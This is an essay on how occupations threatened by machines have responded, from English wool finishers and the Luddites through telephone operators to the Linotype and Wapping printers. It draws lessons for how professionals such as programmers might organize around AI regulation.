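# How threatened professions organize against automation, and what this predicts for the politics of AI

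## What a threatened profession can do, and why only some organize

A threatened profession is an occupation whose members expect a machine to take over a large part of their paid work, whether or not it later does. English wool finishers were one in the early 1800s, followed by typesetters, theater musicians and dockworkers. Some of these workers petitioned or broke machines, others struck or lobbied for protective laws, and a few accepted the machines in return for a guaranteed income. Some programmers, mathematicians and lawyers now expect to lose work to artificial intelligence (AI), software that writes prose and computer code and does mathematics. They have more money, schooling and standing than most of the workers who fought earlier machines. Will they organize against AI?

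Whether and how threatened professions organize could affect more than their own jobs, because governments are deciding how to regulate AI and an organized profession could push those decisions either way. Workplace AI rules are laws or contracts governing how employers may use AI on workers or in place of them. Frontier AI safety rules are laws on how companies develop, test and release the most capable models, and they aim to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A threatened profession has an obvious interest in workplace rules, but it is much less clear whether it would also use its votes to support safety rules or give up those rules in exchange for something it wants more. In the United States, federal law could preempt state laws of both kinds, meaning it could override or forbid them.

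People can be hostile to a technology without acting against it. A programmer can tell a pollster that AI is ruining the trade and then use it all afternoon, and many voters are wary of AI without voting on it. An organization can bargain because it has members, dues, officers and some way of making promises that its members will keep. It need not even be hostile, since a union that was paid well for its consent has a stake in the machine's success. Political blocs that keep voting, giving and lobbying after the dispute that produced them has ended are rarer still. In the strict sense, an anti-AI constituency is a group that votes, gives money or organizes in order to restrict AI, as distinct from people who merely dislike it. Many occupations that resent a machine never organize against it, and some that do organize stop once they reach a settlement.

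### The available responses

Workers who can bargain for a share of the savings from a machine are usually the best placed. To do this they need leverage, which is the ability to harm an employer or government by withholding work, consent or approval. A strike hurts an employer who still needs the strikers to run the old process or bring in the new one, but once the machine works without them, the main effect of a strike is to reduce the employer's wage bill.

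Workers use their leverage to win different things. In a buyout, they accept a machine in return for money, guaranteed income or job security. Under attrition, the workforce shrinks only through retirements and voluntary departures. Both arrangements protect current workers but not the people the employer would have hired next. A staffing rule is a contract term or law that requires a minimum number of people, or a human in a given role. It can keep jobs open for newcomers as well, but the employer pays for it every year and so has a continuing reason to attack it.

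Some occupations assert instead that the work is theirs by right. The sociologist Andrew Abbott uses the term "jurisdiction" for an occupation's recognized right to do a kind of work and to keep others, or machines, from doing it. The claim holds up as long as employers, clients or courts believe that the work takes judgment outsiders lack. It is probably hardest to sustain where anyone can check the result, which is a problem for programmers, whose code either passes its tests or fails, and for mathematicians, whose proofs a computer can sometimes verify.

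A law that protects an occupation can outlast the leverage that won it. The most common kind is occupational licensing, which bans people from doing certain work without a state-issued qualification. A legislature can also write a staffing rule into law. To get either, an occupation needs allies in the legislature and a public justification other than its own income, often safety. The work also has to stay where the law applies, because a state can more easily require a licensed person at a bedside than behind software that a customer buys from abroad.

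Blocking or sabotaging machines works best when they are few, visible and nearby, and only while the saboteurs can escape punishment. An AI model runs in distant data centers and serves thousands of workplaces at once, so destroying an office computer does little to stop it. Staff can still quietly refuse to adopt a tool or to share the knowledge that would make it useful.

Last, people can retrain or leave. This requires no organization, only somewhere better to go, and students who now avoid computer science are doing it before they enter the profession. Leaving also weakens the other options. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the members who care most about a failing organization can easily leave, it loses the people most likely to protest. Professionals who can easily find other work have less need to fight, even though they have more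 resources to do so.

### Who organizes, what they defend and who helps them

People who share an interest do not always organize to pursue it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a law would keep a machine out of some trade, preserving $50 million a year in fees, and that winning it takes a $2 million campaign. If the fees go to five firms, each keeps $10 million a year, and any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If they go to 1,000 self-employed practitioners, each keeps $50,000 a year. Contributions of $2,000 each would cover the campaign, but nobody will put up $2 million alone, and each practitioner does better still if the other 999 pay. The law costs the trade's 10 million customers as much in total as the practitioners gain, but each loses only $5 a year, so hardly any of them will spend an evening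 fighting it.

On Olson's account, the 1,000 practitioners can still organize if their association can withhold something from those who do not pay. This might be cheap insurance, a professional journal or, in a workplace where only union members may work, the job itself. Threatened workers therefore tend to organize better than the consumers who would gain from the machine. AI complicates this because restricting it would also hurt a few very large companies, which are in the same position as the five firms in the example. Programmers, by contrast, number in the millions, and most have never belonged to a union.

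Programmers' large numbers would not necessarily keep them from organizing. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that some shared goods cost about the same to provide however many people enjoy them. A law is a fair example. If it costs no more to win for a million people than for a thousand, a large group needs only a core of members who care enough, or are rich enough, to pay for everybody. Well-paid technical workers might supply such a core, though the theory doesn't predict whether they would want to.

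Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) is more useful on what an occupation defends once it has organized. Abbott argues that professions compete with one another for work and press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. Suppose, for example, that the law lets only a licensed land surveyor certify a property boundary. A technician with a satellite receiver may take every measurement and software may draw the plan, while the surveyor reads it over and signs. The public still thinks of boundaries as surveyors' business. Surveyors have then lost most of the work, but they keep jurisdiction over it and still collect the fee.

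Statutes change more slowly than workplace practice, which can change within a few years, so a profession can keep its legal jurisdiction long after the work has changed. But jurisdiction protects the right to do the work, not the number of jobs. If one surveyor can sign for what ten used to measure, the license survives, but the other nine may lose their jobs. The rival claim to the work comes from whoever sells or uses the machine, such as a software company or a neighboring occupation that can now use it to do the surveyor's work.

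A profession that wants a new law usually needs allies whose motives look better than its own. Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described this pattern in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. The title refers to laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought the trade was immoral. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could quote the Baptists in public while still pleasing the bootleggers.

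If a threatened profession plays the part of Yandle's bootleggers and safety campaigners play the Baptists, the likely result is a law that requires a human in the cab or the clinic. The comparison is unkind and sometimes unfair, since a nurse can want to keep the job and also be right about the risk to patients. Yandle's argument is not a test of whether a given rule is good.

The argument helps show how such alliances can split over the details of a policy. The Baptists presumably wanted the police to arrest the bootleggers too. People who fear a catastrophe from the most capable AI models have no particular reason to care whether an insurer replaces its claims clerks with a weak one, and the clerks' union has no particular reason to care how a laboratory tests a model it never sells. AI companies can also play the bootleggers' role by backing safety rules that only a large company can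 afford to follow.

### Telephone operators and the fights nobody remembers

Historians rarely write about strikes that did not happen. A reader who knows only about the machine breakers and the dockworkers will conclude that skilled workers generally fight automation, and will probably overestimate how often fighting succeeds. A study of how workers respond to automation should therefore include occupations that shrank with little protest, of which US telephone operators were one of the largest.

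Telephone operators connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) reports that they made up about 2% of the country's female workforce in 1920 and were almost entirely young, white, American-born women. They were also about half the staff of AT&T, then the largest employer in the country. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began to recommend mechanical switching for large cities, which would let callers dial numbers themselves. The company expected to need up to 80% fewer operators in those cities. Converting an exchange took two or three years of preparation, but the switch itself took a few minutes. After the switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators in the city fell by 50% to 80%.

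Ordinary methods of matching census records cannot follow women whose surnames changed when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had posted on FamilySearch to match more than 27,000 operators' records to the census ten years later. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and with similar working women from the same neighborhoods. Operators in the cities that switched were less likely to be operators a decade later and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older women in particular left the workforce.

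The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as before, because other occupations grew, especially secretarial work and lower-paid food service. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. This offset was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. It also depended on other office work that the new machine could not do, and AI may well leave less of that work.

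The dial harmed identifiable people, the telephone operators, and they knew how to strike. In April 1919 thousands of them shut down telephone service across much of New England for several days and won a raise (Stephen Norwood, *Labor's Flaming Youth*, 1990). But that dispute was over pay and the right to bargain, and a failed strike in 1923 broke the union. Operators don't seem to have organized anything on that scale against the dial, although most of its spread came after 1923. Dials were on 32% of the telephones in AT&T's Bell system by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

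Feigenbaum and Gross study employment rather than unions, but their figures suggest some reasons. Turnover among operators ran as high as 40% a year. At that rate, an employer that stops hiring goes from 100 operators to 60 in one year and to about 22 in three, without dismissing anybody. That three-year reduction is close to the cut AT&T's engineers had projected, and with turnover of 4% it would take more than 37 years. The real conversions were less smooth, since the switchboards needed staff until the last day. Still, an operator who expected to leave within a couple of years had little reason to pay dues for a fight over what the job would look like in ten. The conversions also came one city at a time, so only a fraction of the workforce faced the loss in any given year. And many of the women who lost the chance to become operators were still in school when the dial arrived, so they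 had no union and no job to strike from.

Dial service did not reach AT&T's whole network until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross trace the delay to the business itself. Call switching was tied to nearly everything else AT&T did, and automatic equipment was profitable only in larger markets. Before crediting a union with delaying a machine, we should therefore check whether the machine was already worth buying.

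### White-collar jobs in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how much AI threatens white-collar work in late 2026. They usually sort occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. High exposure does not by itself mean job loss. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement in US payroll records through June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of less exposed people their age, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the change came mainly through reduced hiring. French results are partly similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found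 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, a drop that Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts at 75,000 contracts a year. But terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In Canada, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Some of the disagreement is about remote work. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million hires in four English-speaking economies, and the apparent effect of AI largely disappeared once they separated it from that of working from home, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their gap persists when they control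 for remote work, though it shrinks when they account for education, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. If AI is the cause, the damage so far resembles the part of the operators' story that produced no movement, because it falls mostly on people who were never hired and have no workplace in which to organize.

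## Wool finishers, stocking knitters and farm laborers in England, 1802 to 1832

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1813 and signed threatening letters with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Most were skilled men who objected to particular machines, or to one use of a machine, though their name has since become an insult for people who reject new technology without thinking. One group, the wool finishers, had argued its case in the courts and in Parliament for years before its Yorkshire members began breaking machines.

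Wool finishers brushed up the loose fibers on the surface of woven cloth, called the nap, and cut them level with heavy hand shears. They were called croppers in Yorkshire and shearmen in the southwest. Around 1803, finishers in Wiltshire earned about 12 shillings a week, while weavers there earned between 7s. 6d. and 10s. British History Online's *Textile industries since 1550* attributes the gap to the finishers' control over who could enter the craft. Most weavers worked at home, but the 1806 parliamentary *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* describes croppers working together in the shops of the larger merchants. According to a history by the Tolpuddle Martyrs museum, the shearmen in the Wiltshire town of Trowbridge ran a closed shop, in which only union members could work, even though unions were illegal.

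Hand spinners had none of these advantages. Machines took over their work in Wiltshire from the late 1780s without disturbance. British History Online suggests this was probably because the spinners were mainly women scattered across the countryside. The complaints came from landlords and parish officers, who saw the cost of poor relief rising. In 1793 they offered to subsidize clothiers, the manufacturers who organized the trade, to keep sending spinning out to the villages. As with the telephone operators, a large female occupation shrank and hardly anyone fought over it.

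### The finishers' case in law

Two machines could do the finishers' work. The gig mill raised the nap of the cloth, and the shearing frame cut it. A statute from the reign of Edward VI, in the mid-1500s, had banned the gig mill, and other old laws required cloth workers to serve an apprenticeship. The finishers wanted the authorities to enforce these laws, which would have given them something close to a licensed trade.

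Opponents of the gig mill used lawsuits and direct action at the same time. In 1795 they prosecuted a Wiltshire man for building one, and lost. When two clothiers in Warminster installed gig mills in April 1802, the shearmen struck, and the strike spread to other towns. Somebody burned down a mill near Trowbridge, causing a loss of £8,000. Legal attempts to have the machines declared a nuisance failed. In 1803 the authorities hanged Thomas Helliker, a 19-year-old apprentice shearman, for the arson, on contradictory evidence.

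Employers then asked Parliament to abolish the old statutes, while weavers and finishers asked it to uphold them. Parliament suspended the laws from 1803 while it took evidence. The committee of 1806 declined to support the workmen's demand to enforce the ban on gig mills. The croppers had an even weaker legal case against the shearing frame, which threatened them more than gig mills did. The frame was a new invention and so fell outside the committee's inquiry, as the economic history *The Industrial Revolution* points out. Parliament repealed the statutes in 1809.

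The croppers also proposed alternatives to banning the machines. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) records proposals to introduce the machines gradually, or to tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on croppers looking for work. The tax would have been a forerunner of the buyouts that dockworkers won in the 1960s, but employers in 1809 could introduce the machines without paying for workers' consent.

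### Machine breaking, 1811 to 1813

The first Luddites were stocking knitters in the villages around Nottingham, who rented their knitting frames and earned a piece rate. They accepted the frame itself, which knitters had used for about two centuries, but objected to how hosiers, the merchants who employed them, were using a wider version. On a wide frame, someone with little training could knit a flat sheet, which the hosier then had cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. The knitters wanted hosiers to stop making these "cut-ups," restore the old piece rates, limit untrained labor, and pay wages in cash rather than goods. They believed that a charter from Charles II entitled them to destroy frames used to make fraudulent goods.

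The stocking knitters at first disabled frames without breaking them. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, early in 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires, without which a frame could not run, and left them in local churches as leverage. The hosiers refused to give way, and on March 11 a crowd broke 50 or 60 frames. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended paying the old prices.

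That agreement held for the summer but collapsed in the autumn, and later agreements also collapsed. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, puts much of the blame on hosiers who ignored them. A hosier who paid less could undersell those who kept their word, and no court would enforce the agreed rate. The knitters therefore had to enforce it themselves, going from village to village and smashing selected frames with hammers. At one hosier's house in November they smashed every wide frame and left the standard ones alone, although they also destroyed his furniture after a defender shot one of the attackers dead.

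Nottingham's leaders offered about £2,000 in rewards to informers, with little result. In March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking stocking frames from 14 years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. The knitters turned to lobbying and within days collected more than 10,000 signatures for a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Lords rejected the bill in July.

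In Yorkshire the croppers began breaking shearing frames in February 1812. By early April they had cleared them from most of the small workshops, whose owners had often bought the machines reluctantly to keep up with larger rivals, but the larger rivals were still running theirs. At Rawfolds mill the owner, William Cartwright, and a guard of soldiers fired on attackers and mortally wounded two of them. Croppers then turned to assassination and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. Randall cites an estimate that perhaps 35,000 soldiers and militiamen were available against the Luddites across the disturbed counties. In January 1813 a special court at York had 17 men hanged, three of them for Horsfall's murder, and organized Luddism ended.

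Workers turned to violence after legal means had failed, most clearly in Yorkshire. According to Randall, the repeal of 1809 left the croppers there with nobody to negotiate with. In the late 1770s, after Parliament rejected a bill to regulate knitters' wages, knitters destroyed about 300 frames belonging to a hosier who had testified against them. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest* reproduces a handbill that cotton weavers near Manchester issued in 1808 after Parliament refused them a minimum wage. Four years later, weavers in the region were attacking power looms.

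The pattern has exceptions. The Wiltshire shearmen burned property in 1802 while their legal case was still unresolved, and the Nottingham knitters broke frames first and petitioned afterwards. Nearly three years passed between the repeal and the Yorkshire attacks, during which war closed export markets and two harvests failed. The loss of legal protection is probably a better explanation of why the croppers gave up on Parliament than of why they acted that winter.

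### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm laborers had neither the croppers' wages nor their union, but in 1830 they began the largest wave of unrest in English history. Their grievances included the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and farmers could staff it with women and boys. Starting in August, laborers broke machines, burned farm property and demanded higher pay, and they signed many of their threatening letters "Swing."

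Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots or whether farmers happened to install them in places that were already restless. They located machines across 9,674 parishes, using official farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, and matched them to a database of more than 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of parishes with one.

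That comparison could mislead in either direction, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. After adjusting for other differences, a parish with only heavy soil had about 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected rioting only through the machines, dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 extra riots per machine. Heavy-soil parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830 and had similar population densities and spending on poor relief, which supports that assumption.

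The figure of 6.4 riots per recorded machine is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3 riots. It is probably so high because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each recorded machine would represent about nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. That is still large, but the evidence that machines caused unrest is much stronger than the evidence for how much they caused.

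The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where a laborer could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because their soil method does not work well on the smaller samples. Still, the comparisons fit Hirschman's argument that people who can leave are less likely to protest. In an article from the American Economic Association, Voth concludes that governments need welfare systems to support workers displaced by new technology, but his data are more direct evidence for the value of other jobs nearby. England already had poor relief in 1830, and laborers also rioted over how little it paid.

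Bad weather, a poor harvest and a lenient sentence help explain why the Swing riots came when they did. The machines alone cannot, since Griffin notes that farmers in West Sussex had used threshing machines for nearly 40 years before rioters attacked them. A frightened court in Kent gave the first machine breakers four days in jail when it could have transported them for seven years, and laborers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication. Later courts were harsher. Nationwide, 19 people were executed and 505 were transported.

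### What resistance delayed

People often cite the Luddites as proof that resisting a machine is futile, and for the Yorkshire croppers it nearly was. In a petition recorded in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, they reported that the county had five gig mills and at most 100 pairs of machine-driven shears in 1806, and 72 mills and 1,462 pairs by February 1817. Of the 3,378 croppers they counted, 763 had full-time work, 1,445 had some work and 1,170 had none. The petitioners had every reason to make conditions look bad, and a postwar slump explains some of the unemployment, but a roughly fifteenfold increase in machine shears leaves little doubt that the trade was moving to machines.

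In Wiltshire, by contrast, all but the most determined clothiers held off from using the machines for several years after the violence of 1802. The shearing frame spread in Trowbridge only after 1816, and some hand finishing survived past 1840. A shearman who was 40 at the time of the strike could have spent most of his remaining working life at the old trade. British History Online finds no sign that the delay hurt the county's cloth industry during the war years. It also notes that the gig mill was difficult to use on fine dyed cloth, so the riots may not explain all of the delay. Some clothiers avoided trouble by sending their cloth elsewhere to be finished, so the local shearmen lost that work anyway.

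The farm laborers may have won the longest delay. Threshing machines did not return to general use in many districts until about 1840, and Griffin considers this arguably the riots' greatest success. A 2017 working paper by Caprettini and Voth, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article omits that result, so the result deserves less weight than the findings on unrest. Farmers may also have lost little by waiting. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued after the riots that the machines were hardly profitable, because the parish had to support the men they displaced. A farmer who paid parish taxes bore part of that cost.

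The machine breakers contributed something to later labor organizations, though it is hard to say how much. In 1824 Parliament repealed the Combination Acts, which had outlawed unions, after an inquiry concluded that the ban made disputes more violent. Gravener Henson, who had led the stocking knitters' lobbying in 1812, helped draft an unsuccessful repeal bill in 1823. Legal unions came too late to help the croppers, but they let later workers bargain over machines without risking execution.

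The croppers had a union, well-paid members and a statute on their side when Yorkshire had five gig mills, and they still lost in Parliament before most of the machines arrived. This makes them poor evidence for an argument by some campaigners who want a labor movement against AI job losses. These campaigners see the Luddites as strategic bargainers who organized after displacement had begun, when their leverage was already slipping, and conclude that today's workers should organize while companies still need them. The advice may still be sound. The croppers lacked the vote and a legal right to organize, both of which threatened professionals in most democracies now have. But they could also walk to the machines that threatened them, while programmers have no such access to a model in a distant data center.

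## Printers, the Linotype and the computer, 1886 to 1986

Compositors, the printers who set type, resemble today's programmers more closely than the croppers do. They were literate and well paid, did technical work on text, and trained for about four years. Unlike programmers, they had a union that controlled entry to much of the trade. They took charge of the Linotype, a typesetting machine of the 1880s, and prospered with it, but the computer eventually ended their occupation.

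A hand compositor picked metal letters out of a case one at a time, arranged them in lines, and put every letter back after printing. Inventors had sold typesetting machines before the Linotype, but somebody still had to sort the used letters. According to History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*, these machines were profitable only if youths or women sorted the letters for low wages. The London Society of Compositors never tolerated that, and London printers rarely used the machines. Some provincial newspapers did, because unions there had less power to stop them.

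The Linotype made sorting unnecessary. Its operator typed at a keyboard, the machine cast each line as a single bar of metal, and the printer melted the bars down afterwards. The New York Tribune installed the first commercial one in July 1886, according to cultureNOW's *Linotype Machine Invented*. The economist George Barnett estimated in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) that about 7,500 were running in the United States and Canada by the start of 1904. An operator set 4,000 to 6,000 ems (a printer's unit of type) an hour, while hand compositors averaged no more than 1,000. After allowing for extra shifts and a shorter working day, Barnett calculated that the machines were doing the work of 36,000 hand compositors.

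### The union claims the keyboard

The International Typographical Union (ITU), which organized printers in both countries, set its policy early. In June 1888, when fewer than 100 Linotypes existed, its convention voted to recognize typesetting machines and to try to have union members run them at the same pay as hand compositors. A year later the union ruled that only trained printers could run them. In Abbott's terms, it was extending its jurisdiction from the type case to the keyboard. Members were reluctant to use the machines at first, and the 1890 convention had to urge them to learn.

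Local unions did most of the practical work of retraining printers. They agreed with employers on lower "learners' scales" of pay for printers in training, and several of the larger locals bought or rented machines for members to practice on. The ITU kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903, because young men learned faster than the displaced compositors and would have taken their places. It also advised locals against cutting the price of hand work to compete with the machine. Its president warned that to compete, hand rates would have to fall by 40% to 60%, and that a printer could then live better doing almost any unskilled job.

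The printers' biggest gain was in hours. Hand compositors had worked about ten hours a day, but by 1904 probably 80% to 90% of union machine operators worked 48 hours a week or less. In the ten largest US cities, union day rates for hand work in 1891 were about 40 cents an hour for a compositor who set 1,000 ems an hour, and machine operators in 1904 earned an average of 51 cents. Eight hours at the machine paid slightly more than ten hours of setting type by hand. Publishers did little to resist the shorter day. A newspaper needs most of its typesetting capacity in the last few hours before it goes to press, and the Linotype made extra capacity for those hours affordable.

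The transition was still painful. In 15 New York printing offices that Barnett describes, employers had installed 293 Linotypes by 1895 and cut the number of printers from 1,512 to 968, during a depression that made other work hard to find. Older men who could not reach a good speed on the keyboard moved to small towns that had no machines yet, or left the trade. Several locals limited members to five days' work a week so that unemployed printers could fill in on the other days.

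After 1897 the demand for printing grew fast enough to more than replace the work the machines had saved. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspapers that had installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before. The publishers had put much of the saving into thicker newspapers, which was lucky for the compositors, as Barnett points out. If publishers had instead cut prices and sold more copies of the same pages, press operators would have had more work, but compositors would have had no more type to set. Similarly, a piece of software can gain a million users without anyone having to write much new code.

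### Why the bargain worked

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the printers' success to the strength of their union. Barnett thought union strength was at best part of the explanation, because non-union offices, which could hire anyone, also hired printers to run their Linotypes. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Publishers did not replace men with lower-paid women either. Women were about 15% of US printers and compositors in 1900 but only about 5% of machine operators in 1904.

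The economics favored skilled operators. A Linotype cost about as much to own, house and power whether its operator was fast or slow. If the machine cost $4 a day, a printer earned $4, and an untrained operator earned $2 but set half as much type, the printer's daily output would cost $8. The untrained operator would take two days to set the same amount, at a cost of $12. Hand compositors could still use nearly everything they knew at the keyboard, except the position of each letter in the type case.

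The evidence from non-union offices does not entirely rule out Gompers's explanation. Many small offices hired operators who had trained at the large union newspapers, so the union's efforts had helped make printers the most convenient people to hire. Barnett also accepts that some large newspapers probably gave the union control of the machines because they feared a boycott. But his comparison with other trades makes it hard to believe that good union policy was enough.

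Glass bottle blowers also had a strong union, which generally cooperated with new machinery. But later versions of the Owens automatic bottle machine produced as much per worker as 18 hand blowers, and the workers who tended them did not need to know how to blow glass. Bottle production grew by 60% in less than 20 years, yet the number of hand blowers and semi-automatic machine operators fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924. Stonecutters resisted machinery instead, and in June 1899 their Chicago union forced every stone-planing machine in the city to stop. Employers responded to such campaigns by using non-union labor or moving the work to non-union plants, and by 1915 about half of the country's stonecutters had lost their place in the trade.

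Barnett concluded that unions had been much better at protecting the wages of the workers who remained than at preventing job losses. Control over who operates a machine protects a craft only while operating it requires the craft's skill and demand grows quickly enough to absorb the extra output. Both conditions held for the compositors. Demand for bottles also grew, but the Owens machine did not require the bottle blowers' skill.

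### New York, 1962 to 1974

By the 1950s the ITU's New York branch, Local 6, had extensive control over typesetting at the city's newspapers. According to Joshua Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2000), even the foremen belonged to the union, members with steady jobs could hire their own substitutes, and publishers introduced new equipment only after negotiating with the union. Publishers also paid printers to set copy that nobody intended to print (*Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*).

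New equipment was by then making the printers' skill less necessary. A typist in another building could punch a paper tape that ran a Linotype automatically. Photocomposition, or "cold type," replaced metal type with photographic images of letters, and computers could calculate line breaks and spacing. The publishers wanted more freedom to use this equipment. Bertram Powers, the new president of Local 6, built an alliance of ten newspaper unions, and his printers went on strike against some of the papers on December 8, 1962. The other publishers locked out their employees, and the dispute lasted 114 days.

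The printers could hold out because the papers could not yet publish without them, and because ITU members across the country gave 3% of their earnings to support them. When the publishers hinted that they might print anyway, the city's labor council sent 25,000 people to surround the New York Times building. President Kennedy publicly criticized the union for making excessive demands. The printers rejected the mayor's proposed settlement by 1,621 to 1,557, TIME reported, then agreed to vote again. The final terms raised their pay and slightly shortened their work week. The terms also strictly limited the use of tape, banned layoffs caused by it and gave the printers a share of the savings.

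The newspapers lost more than $100 million in the strike and 19,000 employees lost $50 million, according to 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever*, and the Daily Mirror closed that October. Sherman (2012) writes in *The Long Goodbye* that the strike helped put four of the city's papers out of business. Television and the move to the suburbs were also hurting them. But a union that shuts down its employers for four months can lose jobs as well as protect them.

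For about a decade the printers kept most of what they had won. In 1965 the publishers bargained away the right to introduce new automation, according to *Bogus!* When the New York Post wanted to install a typesetting computer, Local 6 demanded half the wage savings and the paper gave up the computer, according to TIME's *Unions*. The Newspaper Guild, whose members included reporters, struck the Times in 1965 for a similar veto over new equipment but did not get one. Unions of news writers have since won contract clauses on AI.

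According to an account reproduced by History of Information, Powers went to a trade show in September 1973 disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman whether the latest photocomposition machine was worthwhile. The salesman replied that it was worthwhile enough to make union printers irrelevant. In May 1974, after printers at the Daily News began a slowdown, management showed that it could produce two million copies a day without them, then locked them out for 18 days.

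Powers nevertheless obtained an unusually generous buyout from the Daily News and the Times. The agreement of July 29, 1974, ran for 11 years. It guaranteed lifetime jobs to 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. In return, Freeman explains, the publishers could automate without limit, drop long-standing work rules, ignore seniority in assignments and retraining, and shrink the workforce by attrition. They offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire and gave every printer six months of paid leave. Members approved the contract by 1,009 to 41, TIME's *The Press* reported.

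At least one of the publishers could already print without the union, but they probably paid so much because they wanted to avoid another shutdown like that of 1962. The guarantee was also cheaper than it looked, since it covered a closed list of people, many of them far into their careers. Its cost would fall every year as they retired or died, while the savings from automation would continue. The union's earlier resistance had also lowered the cost by delaying automation while the printers aged. A printer who was 50 when the 1962 strike began was 61 or 62 when the publishers won the freedom to automate, and needed only a few more years of work.

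The Times published its last Linotype edition on July 2, 1978. Within a few years the composing rooms were "ghost towns," in Freeman's words, and the ITU survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America. Freeman calls it a magnificent accomplishment that a generation of printers, like the dockworkers who made a similar bargain, kept their security while their occupation almost disappeared. Like other buyouts, the contract left out future recruits. It also weakened the other newspaper unions, because management could now put out a paper during a strike. Two decades later, the Daily News and the Post were able to attack those unions much more aggressively as a result.

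Printers with job guarantees could exchange them for money long after the work had gone. Unions ended a newspaper strike in Detroit in 1997. According to the CWA, the union that had absorbed the ITU, a later contract there offered about 90 printers with lifetime guarantees $70,000 each and continued health coverage if they retired early.

### Wapping, 1986

London's newspaper printers had similar powers through two unions, the National Graphical Association (NGA) and the Society of Graphical and Allied Trades (SOGAT), which chose who filled production vacancies at the national papers and decided how many people worked each shift. In 1979 the unions won a year-long dispute at Times Newspapers over staffing cuts and a system that would let journalists type articles straight into the computer. According to Blissett, in *Fatally Divided?*, the victory made the printers' workplace leaders more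 confident in their own bargaining. SOGAT's national leadership proposed a milder version of New York's bargain, with more flexible working in return for job security, but production workers at the London papers refused to carry it out.

Rupert Murdoch's News International published the Sun, the News of the World, the Times and the Sunday Times. It had equipped a new plant at Wapping, in London's docklands, and told the unions the plant was for a new paper called the London Post. Maintenance workers warned in June 1985 that the company was preparing to print all its titles there with other staff. The electricians' union, the EETPU, was secretly negotiating to supply a workforce and become the plant's only recognized union, under a no-strike agreement, while saying that its members at Wapping were only installing and testing equipment.

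The printers' jurisdiction thus passed to a neighboring occupation, as Abbott's theory would predict, but the EETPU gained less than it had hoped. *The Wapping Dispute and Labour Law* (1986) notes that the union and News International apparently never signed an agreement. Negotiations stopped on February 11, 1986, when the EETPU accepted instructions from the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, which included a ban on recruiting more members at the company.

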